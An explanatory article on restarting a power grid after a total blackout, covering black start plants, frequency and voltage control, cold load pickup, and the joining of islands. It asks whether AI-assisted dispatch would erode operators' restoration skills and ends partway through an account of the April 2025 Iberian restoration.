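# Restarting a power grid after a total blackout, and whether AI in grid control would erode the human skill it needs

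## What a black start is and who carries it out

A black start is the process of starting a power plant without power from a live network, then using that plant to restart the electricity grid. Grid operators, the organisations that run high-voltage transmission networks, use it after a blackout so wide that they have no working grid to draw power from. Staff start the few plants that can start without outside power, send electricity from them down selected lines to larger plants, and gradually reconnect customers as more generation returns. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), a study from the body that sets North America's grid reliability standards, calls black start operation "extremely rare".

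Grid operators need a special procedure because most power plants consume electricity before they produce any. A coal plant has to grind its fuel, pump water and clean its exhaust, and a nuclear plant has to run coolant pumps and safety systems. *Electric Grid Blackstart* (O'Brien, Cassiadoro and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Department of Energy, puts the start-up need of such plants at 7 to 8 percent of their capacity. For a 600-megawatt coal plant, that is at least 42 megawatts, roughly what 35,000 American homes draw on average. Normally the plant takes this power from the grid.

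Hydroelectric plants need far less power to start, because the water behind the dam already stores the energy. A 500-kilovolt-ampere diesel generator is normally enough to start a 50-megawatt hydro unit, and many large plants also keep a small turbine that staff can start by opening a valve. Some gas turbines start from a battery. Diesel generators do too, and although they are too small to restart a grid, they can start a larger generator. Large batteries can also start power plants. The Imperial Irrigation District, a Californian utility, used a 33-megawatt lithium-ion battery to start a 44-megawatt gas plant, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a battery kept only for this purpose costs more than a diesel generator and mostly sits idle.

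| Plant type | Start-up power, share of capacity | Time to start | Share of black start units registered with NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro | 0.5–1% | 10 minutes to 1 hour | 37% |
| Gas turbine, simple cycle | 1.5–2% | 30 minutes hot, 1 hour cold | 60% |
| Gas turbine, combined cycle | 1.5–2% | 1–4 hours hot, 8–12 hours cold | 1% |
| Coal or oil | 7–8% | 12 hours hot, 24 hours cold | 1% |
| Nuclear | 7–8% | Several days | None |

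Diesel sets make up the remaining 1 percent of the registered units in O'Brien and colleagues' figures, which include no wind or solar plants. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and most of these plants connect through electronics that follow a live grid and cannot set up a new one. Newer "grid-forming" inverters can, and *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) reviews methods for using renewables to restart local networks from the bottom up.

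Nuclear plants need power from the grid during a restart before they can supply any. US rules require a running reactor to have two separate outside power supplies, and a reactor that has shut down still gives off heat that pumps must carry away. PJM (2026), which coordinates the grid in all or part of thirteen US states and the District of Columbia, sets a four-hour target in its restoration manual for restoring outside power to nuclear stations.

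The Federal Register's *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2011) defines a black start unit as one that can either start alone or stay running when the grid around it fails. The unit must also be able to energise dead equipment and control frequency and voltage, and it must be included in the grid operator's restoration plan, which sets out which units, lines and loads to bring back and in what order. Some capable plants are not in the plan, so they amount to an unofficial reserve.

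### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, which is 60 (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Conventional generators on a connected grid all turn in step with it. A typical steam turbine in North America turns once per cycle, or 3,600 times a minute. If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. One more factory has no noticeable effect on a large grid, but small changes in load matter on an island, a part of the grid that runs on its own. PJM's rule of thumb for small islands is that disconnecting 6 percent of the load raises the frequency by 1 hertz. On a 100-megawatt island, that is 6 megawatts, or about 3,000 electric kettles. By the same arithmetic, an uncorrected shortfall of 15 megawatts would lower the island's frequency to 57.5 hertz, and in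 PJM's Mid-Atlantic zone generators disconnect after five seconds at that level.

Voltage is like water pressure in a pipe. An American wall socket supplies 120 volts, while PJM's largest lines run at 500,000 volts and above. During a restoration, PJM generally keeps voltage between 90 and 105 percent of its normal value, which would be 108 to 126 volts at the socket. Low voltage can stall motors, and high voltage can break down insulation and wreck transformers. High voltage is the more pressing danger early in a restart, when long lines are live but few customers are drawing power.

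The reason is reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in vars. Motors absorb it, and a running household refrigerator takes roughly 100 vars. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces it, which raises the voltage. PJM puts the output of its biggest lines at about 1.7 million vars per mile, as much as 17,000 refrigerators would absorb. A hundred miles of line with no customers on the end can therefore overwhelm the small plant that feeds it. Operators counter this by switching in reactors, large coils that absorb the surplus, and by holding generator voltage low when they energise a line.

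### Local outages, total blackouts and where the first power comes from

In an ordinary outage, the transmission grid stays live. If a tree brings down a line, a crew repairs it and someone closes a switch to reconnect the street. The crew hardly has to think about frequency, because thousands of megawatts of generation elsewhere are holding it steady.

Under the European rules, as EUR-Lex's *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration* summarises them, a transmission system is in a "blackout state" when part or all of it has stopped operating. O'Brien and colleagues list 27 major blackouts from 2001 to 2021. The largest, in India in July 2012, affected 620 million people. Most of the 27 stopped short of complete collapse, although black start units often sped up the recovery. Even very large blackouts therefore seldom give operators practice in restarting a grid that has shut down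 completely.

If a neighbouring grid is still live, it can supply the first power through an interconnector, a line that joins the two systems. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) calls this a top-down strategy, meaning one that needs help from other grid operators. It gives the operator a strong, steady frequency to attach to. A bottom-up strategy needs no such help, so it works even when the neighbouring grids are down. Each black start unit feeds a cranking path, the lines and transformers that carry power to the next plant. Separate powered areas, called islands, grow around these units, and the operator later joins them together. Until then, the operator has to run several small, weak grids at once.

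Most grid operators prepare both to restart from their own plants and to draw power from neighbouring grids. The regulation's chapter on the *Restoration Plan*, as retained in British law, requires a grid operator to weigh its available power sources, the state of its interconnectors, and the likely duration and risks of each route, and to consider combining the routes. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin et al., 2025) reports that after the April 2025 blackout, Spain drew on France and Morocco as well as its own plants, while Portugal black-started a large gas plant. North American planners assume less help from neighbours. PJM concluded from the 2003 blackout that its plan should work without outside power, and in NERC's survey companies generally left imports out of their plans, though several would consider using them during an actual restoration.

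### Who does what

The control-room operator on shift directs switching and generation. After a blackout, the operator first finds out what is still running and what is damaged, then chooses a strategy, assigns parts of the plan to colleagues and gives the instructions. In PJM's territory, control-room operators at the local transmission companies act first, restoring their own zones under plans approved beforehand. While a zone is cut off from its neighbours, its company may restore or disconnect customers at whatever rate it thinks reasonable.

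In North America, a reliability coordinator oversees several grid operators, approves the restoration plans in its area and coordinates the joining of islands. NERC's study covered all 11 reliability coordinators in the US parts of the Eastern and Western Interconnections, the two large synchronised grids on either side of the Rockies. PJM is a reliability coordinator and also directs the restoration of all lines at 500 kilovolts and above. In Europe, grid operators divide the equivalent work among themselves. One acts as "frequency leader" for a separated region, and one acts as "resynchronisation leader" when two regions reconnect.

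Plant staff start the units and keep them stable, and the best-performing unit on an island is used to hold its frequency. If a disturbance has split PJM's grid and the frequency has fallen to 59.75 hertz and is still dropping, plant staff raise output without waiting for telephoned instructions.

Field switching crews go to substations, the fenced yards of transformers and circuit breakers where lines meet, and operate by hand whatever the control room cannot operate remotely. Their time is limited because the batteries that run a substation's controls during a blackout last between 4 and 70 hours in NERC's survey, and most companies design them to last eight.

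Distribution companies own the lower-voltage lines to homes and businesses. They reconnect customers in blocks when control room operators ask, because generators on a small electrical island need load added in measured amounts. WECC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, the British Columbian version of the mandatory restoration standard, covers plant operators, grid operators, and any distribution company named in the restoration plan.

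### The systems in the control room

Operators see the grid through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which brings measurements to the control room and sends switching commands to substations. The energy management system runs on top of it, a set of programs that turn those measurements into information operators can act on. One program, the state estimator, calculates the most likely voltages and flows across the whole network from incomplete readings. Another tests what would happen if a given line or plant failed. Automatic generation control adjusts plants to hold the frequency, and economic dispatch picks the cheapest mix of plants to meet demand.

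After a blackout, much of this is missing. PJM begins with manual control wherever it lacks the data for automatic control, giving out adjustments in whole numbers over a group telephone call. It can do only limited testing for the next failure until most of the main transmission system is back. Economic dispatch and the energy market return later still. The programs that do much of the routine work on an ordinary day are therefore among the last things to return, and people have to do that work in the meantime.

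### The question, and three skills that could be lost

Almost everyone who learns to restart a grid learns through training rather than a real restart. Black start plants in NERC's survey typically train their staff once a year, and most of the companies that would carry out a restoration plan practise on a training simulator, a computer model of the grid shown on control-room screens. Meanwhile, software is taking over more of the daily work. Automatic generation control began this shift long ago, and AI-assisted dispatch, in which machine-learning systems forecast, recommend or carry out control-room actions in normal operation, would extend it. The worry is that this could lead to skill decay, the loss of a learned skill through lack of use, because a restart might come to depend on people who have spent years watching software do the work.

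Whether AI in grid control would erode the skill of restarting a grid depends on how much of that skill operators gain from ordinary shifts. If they learn restoration almost entirely in the simulator, automating those shifts may do little harm. If they also rely on a feel for the grid that comes only from daily work, the loss could be serious, and an annual drill might not reveal it. A restart uses at least three distinct skills, and the answer may differ for each.

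Judgment in the control room is the ability to decide well when the plan no longer fits. No one can foresee every combination of failures, which is why O'Brien and colleagues describe restoration plans as general strategies and guidelines. Under PJM's manual, when actual conditions differ from those its engineers studied, the operator "shall use professional judgment" to change the plan. That may mean choosing between a quick cranking path with a doubtful transformer and a slow one without it, or waiting to reconnect customers whom the island could probably supply. This is the skill that AI-assisted dispatch affects most directly, because a system that recommends actions does part of the deciding.

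Manual switching in the field takes physical and procedural skill. A crew has to reach the substation, identify the right breaker, confirm that closing it is safe and operate it, perhaps at night with the station battery running down. Remote control through SCADA made much of this work unnecessary in normal operation, long before anyone proposed machine learning for control rooms. If crews are out of practice, remote control is more likely the cause, and keeping AI out of dispatch would not help them.

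Knowledge of one's own network is more local than either. It includes which hydro plant is short of water this month, which old breaker sticks, and how power will divide among parallel lines when one of them is connected. The energy management system normally calculates that division, but the operator may have to estimate it by hand during a restoration, according to PJM's manual. An operator who moved from the hydro-rich Pacific Northwest to a region that restarts from gas turbines would bring good judgment but still have to learn most of this.

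## Restarting a dead grid, step by step

Restarts differ in detail but follow much the same order. Operators find out what is dead and what is damaged, open breakers, start a black start unit and use it to energise the cranking path. Then they start the next plant, add customers in blocks, join the islands and reconnect everything else. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (Zou, Nikzad and colleagues, 2026) groups the work into four phases: dividing the grid into sections, recovering generators, recovering load and synchronising the sections. In practice the phases overlap, because a generator needs customers to feed almost as soon as it is running.

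A small imaginary island makes the dangers easier to see. Its generation totals 200 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that counts both useful and reactive power, and it runs at Europe's 50 hertz. A 100-kilometre, 400-kilovolt line leads to the next plant.

### Finding out what is dead and clearing a path

After a collapse, alarms flood the control room, and the display may not show the true condition of the equipment. A line that looks fine on the screen may be lying on the ground, and a transformer may have locked itself out because of odd currents during the shutdown, although nothing is wrong with it. PJM tells operators not to rely on displayed switch positions at this stage when they judge whether equipment is fit for service, and to have field staff confirm the important readings.

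The operator has to decide what to trust and where to send the available crews. Checking everything would be safest, but it takes hours, and the batteries that operate the breakers are draining. If the operator energises a damaged line, protective relays disconnect it and may also trip the only running generator, forcing the operator to start again with less battery charge.

Some generators may have kept running and supplying a pocket of customers around them. PJM gives these units priority for extra load, because they need to run above their minimum output to be stable, and a stable unit can send cranking power to its neighbours. These units can change the whole restart strategy, since a plan written for a complete blackout might begin at a distant hydro plant even though a nearby gas plant is still running.

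After a collapse, many breakers are still closed, so a dead line may still connect to other lines, transformers and several towns. Closing one breaker at the power plant would energise all of them at once, and the plant would almost certainly trip. The operator therefore opens breakers first. Opening every breaker at a substation is a simple instruction to give and remember, but someone has to close them all again later. Opening only those around the cranking path is quicker, provided the operator is sure about each breaker left closed.

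The energy stored in substation batteries also limits the choice. According to PJM, a common design standard is enough capacity for one full operation of each device over eight hours. Repeated attempts at the same switching can use up that capacity.

The operator also disconnects capacitor banks, which produce reactive power and would raise the voltage. PJM leaves them off until about 40 percent of the system's load is back.

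### The first unit and the first line

The restoration plan normally names the first unit to start, but the operator has to judge whether it is still the right one. The river may be too low for a hydro unit, or whatever caused the blackout may have damaged the chosen unit's starting equipment. The operator also has to consider fuel, since a unit that starts and then runs out is worse than one that starts an hour later.

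NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, requires each of the main plants it contracts to restart the grid to supply at least 50 megawatts continuously, absorb at least 50 megavars (MVAr) of reactive power, and take on customer demand in blocks of at least 10 megawatts.

The second of those requirements matters as soon as the operator energises a line. A high-voltage line behaves like a long capacitor, and the reactive power it produces is

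Q = V²B

where V is the voltage and B is the susceptance, a measure of the line's capacitance at the grid's frequency. At 3.8 microsiemens per kilometre, the imaginary line has a susceptance of 380 microsiemens, so

Q = (400,000)² × 0.00038 ≈ 61 million vars, or 61 MVAr.

A plant that only just met NESO's minimum could not absorb this reactive power. Charging depends on the square of the voltage, so energising the line at 90 percent of normal voltage would cut it to about 49 MVAr, which the plant could just absorb. The operator could also switch in a reactor or first connect some customers near the plant, whose motors absorb reactive power. A lower-voltage route would help too. PJM's figures put a 230-kilovolt overhead line at 0.3 MVAr per mile, less than a fifth of what a 500-kilovolt one produces. A mile of 345-kilovolt underground cable, however, produces as much reactive power as 19 to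 37 miles of overhead line at the same voltage.

The voltage rises less when the source has a high short-circuit strength, S_sc, which is the power it could deliver into a dead short. Connecting the line multiplies the voltage at its starting end by roughly 1 / (1 − Q/S_sc), where Q is the line's 61 MVAr. On a large grid, S_sc may be 10,000 MVA or more, and the voltage would rise by less than 1 percent. A plant running alone might have an S_sc of 500 MVA, and the same line would raise the voltage by about 14 percent until the generator's voltage regulator responded. PJM usually limits voltage during restoration to 5 percent above normal.

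The regulator responds by weakening the magnetic field in the generator's rotor. If the line produces more reactive power than the generator can absorb, the voltage can keep rising even with the field at its minimum, a condition called self-excitation. Relays should then disconnect the generator. If they act too slowly, the high voltage may disable a transformer needed for the restart.

The far end of an open line also has a higher voltage than the near end. The difference is about half a percent over 100 kilometres and around 5 percent over 300. An operator who watches only the plant's meter can miss it.

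### Getting the next plant started

At the far end of the line is a transformer, and energising it brings a different problem. The magnetic flux in its core builds up as voltage is applied over time. In steady operation the flux swings between equal peaks, +Φ and −Φ. If a breaker closes just as the voltage passes through zero, the first swing can reach

Φ_first = 2Φ + Φ_r

where Φ_r is any magnetism left in the core from before. The iron cannot carry that much flux. It saturates, and for a moment the transformer draws several times its full-load current. If the breaker closes at the peak of the voltage wave instead, the first swing reaches only Φ + Φ_r.

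A strong grid absorbs this inrush, but on a small island it can pull the voltage down, distort the waveform, or trip a relay that reacts to the current as it would to a short circuit. The distorted current can also resonate with a long, lightly loaded line and cause an overvoltage that lasts for seconds. For its biggest lines, PJM advises energising the line and the transformer separately, and energising transformers from the lower-voltage side where possible.

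PJM also wants operators to adjust a transformer's taps, the settings that determine its voltage ratio, before energising it. At a dead substation the motor that moves the taps may have no power, so a crew may have to turn the mechanism by hand or bring a generator.

Power has now reached the next plant, and its staff can start the pumps and fans. A large motor draws about six times its normal current while it gets up to speed. A 6-MVA pump motor therefore looks like a load of about 36 MVA, and the voltage dips by roughly

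ΔV/V ≈ S_start / (S_sc + S_start) = 36 / 536 ≈ 7 percent.

On a 10,000-MVA grid the dip would be under half a percent. A motor's turning force falls with the square of the voltage, so at 90 percent voltage the motor has 81 percent of its usual force. If that is too little to turn the pump, the motor stalls and keeps drawing its starting current, which holds the voltage down for everything else. Plant staff therefore start large motors one at a time.

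The operator's larger decision is which plant to start next. PJM gives priority to units that are still hot and can be back within four hours, then to units that are good at holding frequency. Large plants are at a disadvantage at first because they can need so much power to start. The 600-megawatt coal plant would take 42 megawatts, a fifth of the imaginary island's capacity, before producing any power.

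Even a plant that starts successfully can upset the island. Zou and colleagues describe how a starting unit first consumes power, then climbs to its minimum output before the operator can adjust it up or down. If that minimum is 60 megawatts, the operator must make room for it by turning down the first plant or having six 10-megawatt blocks of customers ready to connect. Otherwise the frequency rises, and the new unit may trip soon after it connects.

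Customers may find these priorities hard to understand. In PJM's territory, a neighbouring company's request for cranking power takes priority over reconnecting more of a company's own customers. A town next to a live line can therefore go without power for hours while the electricity is used to start another company's plant.

### Adding customers in blocks

Every block of customers slows the generators. For the first moments the extra energy comes from their spinning mass, which engineers describe with an inertia constant, H. It is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the machines' full rated output. At 4 seconds, the imaginary island has 800 megajoules stored in its rotors. If the operator connects 10 megawatts, the frequency starts to fall at

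df/dt = ΔP × f / (2HS) = (10 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 200) ≈ 0.31 hertz per second.

Within a few seconds the governors respond, opening the turbines' valves as their speed falls. Most governors follow a setting called droop. With 5 percent droop, output rises from zero to full as the frequency falls by 5 percent, which here is 2.5 hertz. If all 200 MVA can produce useful power, ten megawatts is a twentieth of the island's capacity, so the frequency settles a twentieth of 2.5 hertz, or 0.125 hertz, below where it began. The operator then has a plant raise its output setting to bring the frequency back.

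The frequency dips further before it settles. At the initial rate, it would fall by more than 0.6 hertz in two seconds, and valves, boilers and water columns take time to respond. Zou and colleagues treat the lowest point, the nadir, as critical because it can trigger relays that disconnect customers automatically. The usual rule is to connect no more than 5 percent of running capacity at once. They object that this rule doesn't account for how much inertia is online or how fast the generators respond, so it may be too strict on one island and too lax on another. The objection is fair, but an operator without a working dynamic model still needs a limit, and 5 percent is easy to work out on paper.

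A training exercise in PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), a student guide for operators, shows why the starting frequency matters. An island has 1,500 megawatts of capacity with 5 percent droop and is running at 59.9 hertz. The 5 percent rule permits a 75-megawatt block of load, which would lower the frequency by 0.15 hertz to 59.75, the bottom of PJM's normal restoration range, leaving no margin. An operator who first raised the frequency to 60.1 hertz could connect the same customers and settle at 59.95.

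In another exercise, the frequency on an island with 900 megawatts of load is 59.48 hertz and still dropping. Under PJM's rule of cutting 6 percent of load for each hertz to be regained, the operator would need to cut about 28 megawatts to get back to 60, which may mean disconnecting some customers who got power back only ten minutes earlier.

The 6 percent rule seems to contradict the droop calculation. If the imaginary island were carrying 160 megawatts, a 10-megawatt change would move its frequency by about 1 hertz under the rule and by 0.125 hertz under the formula. The results probably differ because the formula assumes that every governor is free to respond and has output to spare. An island whose frequency is already falling may meet neither condition. An operator who uses the droop figure when all the island's plants are near full output will badly underestimate the frequency change.

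Some plants respond poorly to a fall in frequency even when they have spare capacity. PJM notes that many generators have control systems that improve efficiency by limiting how quickly the turbine valves move, and that these usually weaken this response. During a restoration, plant staff have to run the generators in a mode that lets the governors act.

The island must also survive losing its largest generator. Under PJM's rules of thumb, a steam unit can suddenly pick up load equal to 5 percent of its rating, a hydro unit 15 percent and a gas turbine 25 percent. In one of PJM's examples, an island has 300 megawatts of steam plant, 400 of gas turbines and 100 of hydro. Those can pick up 15, 100 and 15 megawatts, a total of 130. If the island relies on generator response alone, no unit should carry more than about 130 megawatts.

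Relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls can add to this margin, but they are dangerous early in a restart. Connecting even a modest block of load can push a small island's frequency low enough to trip them. If they disconnect too much, the frequency rises sharply and the generators may overspeed. PJM therefore advises operators to begin with customers whose relays are off, and later to limit relay-controlled load to half the total margin.

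### Why a cold block is bigger than it looks

These sums all depend on the size of the block, which the operator doesn't really know after a long outage. If 100 homes each have a 3-kilowatt electric heater that runs a third of the time on a normal evening, about 33 heaters are on at any moment, and together they draw about 100 kilowatts. After several hours without power, every house is cold, so all 100 heaters come on at once when power returns and draw 300 kilowatts.

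This is the main cause of cold load pickup, the surge above normal demand when customers are reconnected. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* divides the surge into two parts. First, motors and local transformers draw starting currents for a few seconds. Then heaters, air conditioners and refrigerators, all running at once, keep demand high for minutes or hours, initially at several times the normal level.

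If cold load doubles the imaginary island's 10-megawatt block, the operator has connected 10 percent of capacity instead of the expected 5. The frequency falls at 0.62 hertz per second and settles 0.25 hertz low. The surge can also overload the local line. According to *Evaluating the Magnitude and Duration of Cold Load Pick-up*, demand can exceed the line's normal peak and in extreme cases damage equipment.

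The remedy in that study is to reconnect a line in sections, which works, but every section needs a switch that someone can operate, and each extra step takes time. The longer the power is off, the larger the surge when it returns, until the outage is long enough that every heater comes on at once. Beyond that, a longer outage doesn't raise the peak in demand, but it makes the peak last longer because the houses are colder.

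*Local Cold Load Pick-up Estimation Using Customer Energy Consumption Measurements* (2024) proposes improving estimates of the surge with data from customers' smart meters. Until such forecasts are in regular use, the operator has to rely on the load before the blackout, the weather, the length of the outage and past surges in similar neighbourhoods. Rooftop solar makes the load before the blackout misleading. A district that drew 10 megawatts at noon may have been using 15 and generating 5, and the panels usually don't start supplying again until several minutes after power returns.

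### Joining two islands

When both sides of a breaker have running generators, the operator has to match their voltage, frequency and phase before closing it. Connecting a live line to a dead one needs no matching.

Phase is the position of each side's voltage wave in its cycle. Two islands can both run at exactly 50 hertz and 400 kilovolts with one reaching its peak as the other reaches its trough. If the voltages are equal in size and differ in phase by an angle δ, the voltage across the open breaker is

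ΔV = 2V sin(δ/2).

When two islands are 10 degrees out of phase, the voltage across the open breaker between them is 17 percent of normal. At 60 degrees it equals the full normal voltage, and at 180 degrees it is double. Closing the breaker at a wide angle sends a huge current between the islands and wrenches every generator shaft towards a common position, which can wreck equipment and black out both islands.

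When two parts of a grid run at different frequencies, the phase angle between them drifts. A difference of 0.1 hertz changes the angle by 36 degrees a second, or a full circle every ten seconds. If a breaker takes a tenth of a second to close, the angle shifts by a harmless 3.6 degrees in that time. With a difference of 1 hertz, it shifts by 36 degrees.

Staff use a dial called a synchroscope to judge when to close the breaker. Its pointer shows the phase difference between the two islands and turns at the difference in frequency. PJM has staff close the breaker while the pointer moves slowly in the "fast" direction. Alternatively, a synchro-check relay can block the breaker from closing unless the two sides match closely enough. PJM forbids joining islands without one of these devices, which rules out many substations. The site must also have reliable contact with the operator in charge.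 Operators normally adjust the smaller island to match the larger one because that takes less generation.

The operator also chooses when to join islands. Two islands like the imaginary one would together have twice the spinning mass, so the same 10-megawatt block would lower the frequency half as fast, which is a reason to join them early. But if one island is barely holding its frequency, joining it to a healthy one can bring down both. PJM requires each side to show first that it can control its own voltage and frequency. The people in the control room decide how long each side must hold steady to show this.

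Once the islands join, one company controls the frequency and the other adjusts its plants to hold an agreed flow across the connecting line. If both tried to correct the frequency independently, they could work against each other. A single line is a fragile link, so the next step is usually to close a second one.

### Reconnecting the rest

As the island grows, frequency becomes less of a worry and operators bring the biggest lines back into use. PJM's operators look for at least 600 megawatts of generation nearby before energising 500-kilovolt lines without a detailed study. They also want 30 megawatts of generating capacity and 20 megawatts of load for every mile of line that will be live.

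In one exercise in the student guide, the trainee works out how much more line an operator can energise, given 15 miles of live line, 3,000 megawatts of capacity and 1,760 megawatts of load. The capacity would support 100 miles in total and the load 88, so these figures alone would allow 73 more. But the exercise also gives a voltage of about 515 kilovolts, and PJM's manual calls for 475 or lower at the sending end before a line is energised. A trainee who ignored the voltage and energised more line could cause an overvoltage.

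If the island can connect to a large live grid, most of the frequency problem disappears. Once companies have joined the Eastern Interconnection, PJM no longer requires them to calculate their margin for losing a generator. Reconnecting customers still takes time, because distribution companies must switch thousands of local lines without overloading them with cold load. After the 2025 blackout, Red Eléctrica had every transmission substation in Spain live by 4:00 in the morning and 99.95 percent of demand back by 7:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

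Britain is planning for a slower restoration. By 31 December 2026, NESO must be able to restore 60 percent of peak demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours and all of it within five days. To meet those times, it has worked with network companies on ways to run local restoration plans in parallel and connect blocks of customers faster.

### The clocks that are running

Throughout the restart, equipment is running out of stored energy or cooling down. PJM's manual gives these limits.

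| Equipment | Time | What the time means |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | 2 hours | Minimum time it must be able to cope without outside power |
| Breakers insulated with sulphur hexafluoride gas | 1–6 hours | Gas gets too cold or loses pressure, and the breaker stops working |
| Nuclear plant | 4 hours | Target for restoring outside power |
| Substation battery | 8 hours | Minimum design life for controls and relays |
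| Control centre | 24 hours | Minimum backup supply |
| Nuclear plant after a controlled shutdown | 24–48 hours | Normal time to return to service |

The gas-insulated breakers at a substation may stop working while its battery still has six hours left. Breakers driven by compressed air also lose pressure, and operators must check the oil pressure in oil-filled cables before energising them. Operators therefore try to send power to important substations early, even if they can't yet supply customers there.

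Steam turbines have a less obvious deadline. Their rotors run very hot and can bend as they cool, so plant staff must keep them turning slowly after a shutdown. If power arrives soon enough, staff can restart the turbine while it is still hot. Otherwise, they may have to let it cool and then warm it gradually. A short delay on the cranking path could therefore postpone a combined-cycle gas plant's restart by most of a working day.

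PJM's operators aim to restore outside power to nuclear plants within four hours, and must restore it whether or not the reactors could later help supply customers. Diesel generators power the plant's cooling in the meantime, and US plants are not allowed to use them to supply other power stations. In April 2025, Spain's nuclear plants waited between 5 and 15 hours for secure outside power, according to the Spanish nuclear regulator CSN's *Informe resumen sobre los eventos y las actuaciones de las CCNN* (2026). At three of the five sites, some lines failed again after they had come back. The diesels worked and the reactors stayed safe, but every wait exceeded PJM's target, which suggests that the target could be hard to meet in a blackout that covers a whole country.

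### What a procedure can settle, and what it can't

Much of this belongs in a written restoration plan. Engineers can calculate the charging of every line beforehand, choose cranking paths that the black start units can support, and list the substations with synchroscopes. They can also set the voltage for energising a line and the frequency at which operators must disconnect customers. Operators on shift should not have to work out whether to supply a nuclear plant before a shopping centre, or whether 60 degrees is too wide a phase angle for closing a breaker. For these decisions, a rule is faster than judgment and more reliable when operators are tired. Software can also work out much of the restoration order in advance.

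Operators still have to make estimates to apply many of the rules. To follow "Connect no more than 5 percent", someone has to estimate how much a particular district will draw on a January evening after six hours without power. The limits can also change with the quality of the information. PJM asks for 20 megawatts of load per mile of 500-kilovolt line if there is no detailed study, but accepts 3 if there is one and enough equipment nearby to absorb the reactive power. The operator has to know whether that study still describes the grid. PJM also accepts that particular situations may justify energising a line when not all the guidelines are met, and the operator has to recognise those situations.

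The hardest choices come when two deadlines compete. Suppose a hot gas plant has an hour left in its restart window, and a nuclear plant in the other direction has been relying on diesel generators for three hours. Only one crew is free. The direct line to the gas plant may be damaged, and the alternative route passes through a substation whose breakers are losing pressure. PJM's priorities help by putting nuclear safety first, but the operator must still judge whether the diesels are reliable enough to let the crew work on the gas plant for twenty minutes first, which could make the supply to both plants steadier.

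Sometimes the procedure was written for a different event. CSN found that the procedures for restoring power to Spain's nuclear plants assumed a local outage rather than the total loss that happened. Power from the hydro plants came back quickly, but staff had to keep adapting the procedure and repeat the switching many times. CSN judged that the control rooms responded well, so the difficulty came from the procedure and not from a lack of skill.

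Authority to adapt also matters, because an operator who knows the right move loses some of the benefit if they have to phone for permission. In 2024, the company that owns the transmission network in England and Wales complained that Britain's grid codes gave it less autonomy during a restoration than its two Scottish counterparts. NESO records that this makes the process slower, particularly when carrying out local restoration plans.

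Ordinary shifts probably prepare operators for some of these judgments better than others. Someone who has watched the same districts through several winters has a basis for guessing what they will draw when cold, and someone who deals with faulty readings every week will be slower to believe a suspicious one. But an operator on a large, healthy grid almost never has to hold a small island's frequency by hand, whether or not software is running the dispatch.

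## How Spain and Portugal were restored in April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. Control-room operators at Red Eléctrica and REN, the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators, had to rebuild it. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. To investigate, ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, led by engineers from two countries the blackout had not affected. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. All times are Spanish, one hour ahead of Portugal.

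The blackout began with high voltage. Shortly after noon, power and voltage started to swing across the grid, and Red Eléctrica damped the swings with measures that also raised the voltage. Some conventional plants were absorbing less reactive power than they should have, and wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage. Staff had to connect reactors by hand, which took too long, and ENTSO-E's expert panel now recommends more automatic voltage control. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's conclusions, 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five provinces about a second after that. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and tripped more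 plants. About ten seconds later, the whole peninsula had lost power.

### The grids that stayed live

In the last seconds before the blackout, relays disconnected the lines to Morocco and France. Red Eléctrica argues in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that this disconnection sped up the restoration because it left a live grid at each end of the country. A corner of south-west France lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe was barely affected.

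The Balearic Islands' grid also kept running, and no customers there lost power. It lost the 96.5 megawatts it was importing from the mainland, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz, according to the June 2025 report of a committee set up by the Spanish government. Local plants made up the shortfall. Portugal had no neighbouring grid that still had power, since its only land border is with Spain.

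### Spain starts from France and Morocco

Spanish rules require certain plants to help restore the grid. Red Eléctrica and the plants' owners had drawn up restoration plans for seven zones, all relying on black start hydro plants. The overall strategy also included the interconnectors with France and Morocco, which were the first to supply power on the day.

At 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, Red Eléctrica re-energised its first substation, Hernani in the Basque Country, with power from France. Power from Morocco reached the south at 13:04, with 100 megawatts of support. At 13:07 the first customers got their supply back, with 31 megawatts of demand reconnected at Irún, on the French border. At 13:35 a second line from France brought power to Vic, in Catalonia.

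Spanish hydro plants were starting at the same time, and several began their black starts within the first hour, according to a timeline from SEP, the Polish association of electrical engineers. This may explain why accounts differ on how the restoration began. Balkan Green Energy News reported that ENTSO-E's first data showed it beginning with hydro black starts in both countries. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the factual report, describes Spain starting from the interconnectors and adding black starts later. The substation times support the presentation's account, although the two efforts clearly overlapped.

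By 15:30 Spain had eight black start islands, according to Power Peak Digest. The Spanish government instead describes three main islands, with the Basque Country and Catalonia supported by power from France and the south by power from Morocco. Smaller islands grew around hydro plants in the Duero valley, Galicia, and Asturias and Cantabria, and operators later joined them to the main ones. Operators set up another at Ribarroja on the Ebro to supply a power station's own equipment. The first thermal unit (one driven by a steam or gas turbine) connected at 15:14.

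At 16:30, four hours after the collapse, Spain's grid was supplying 1,905 megawatts of demand, of which 1,375 (72 percent) came from France.

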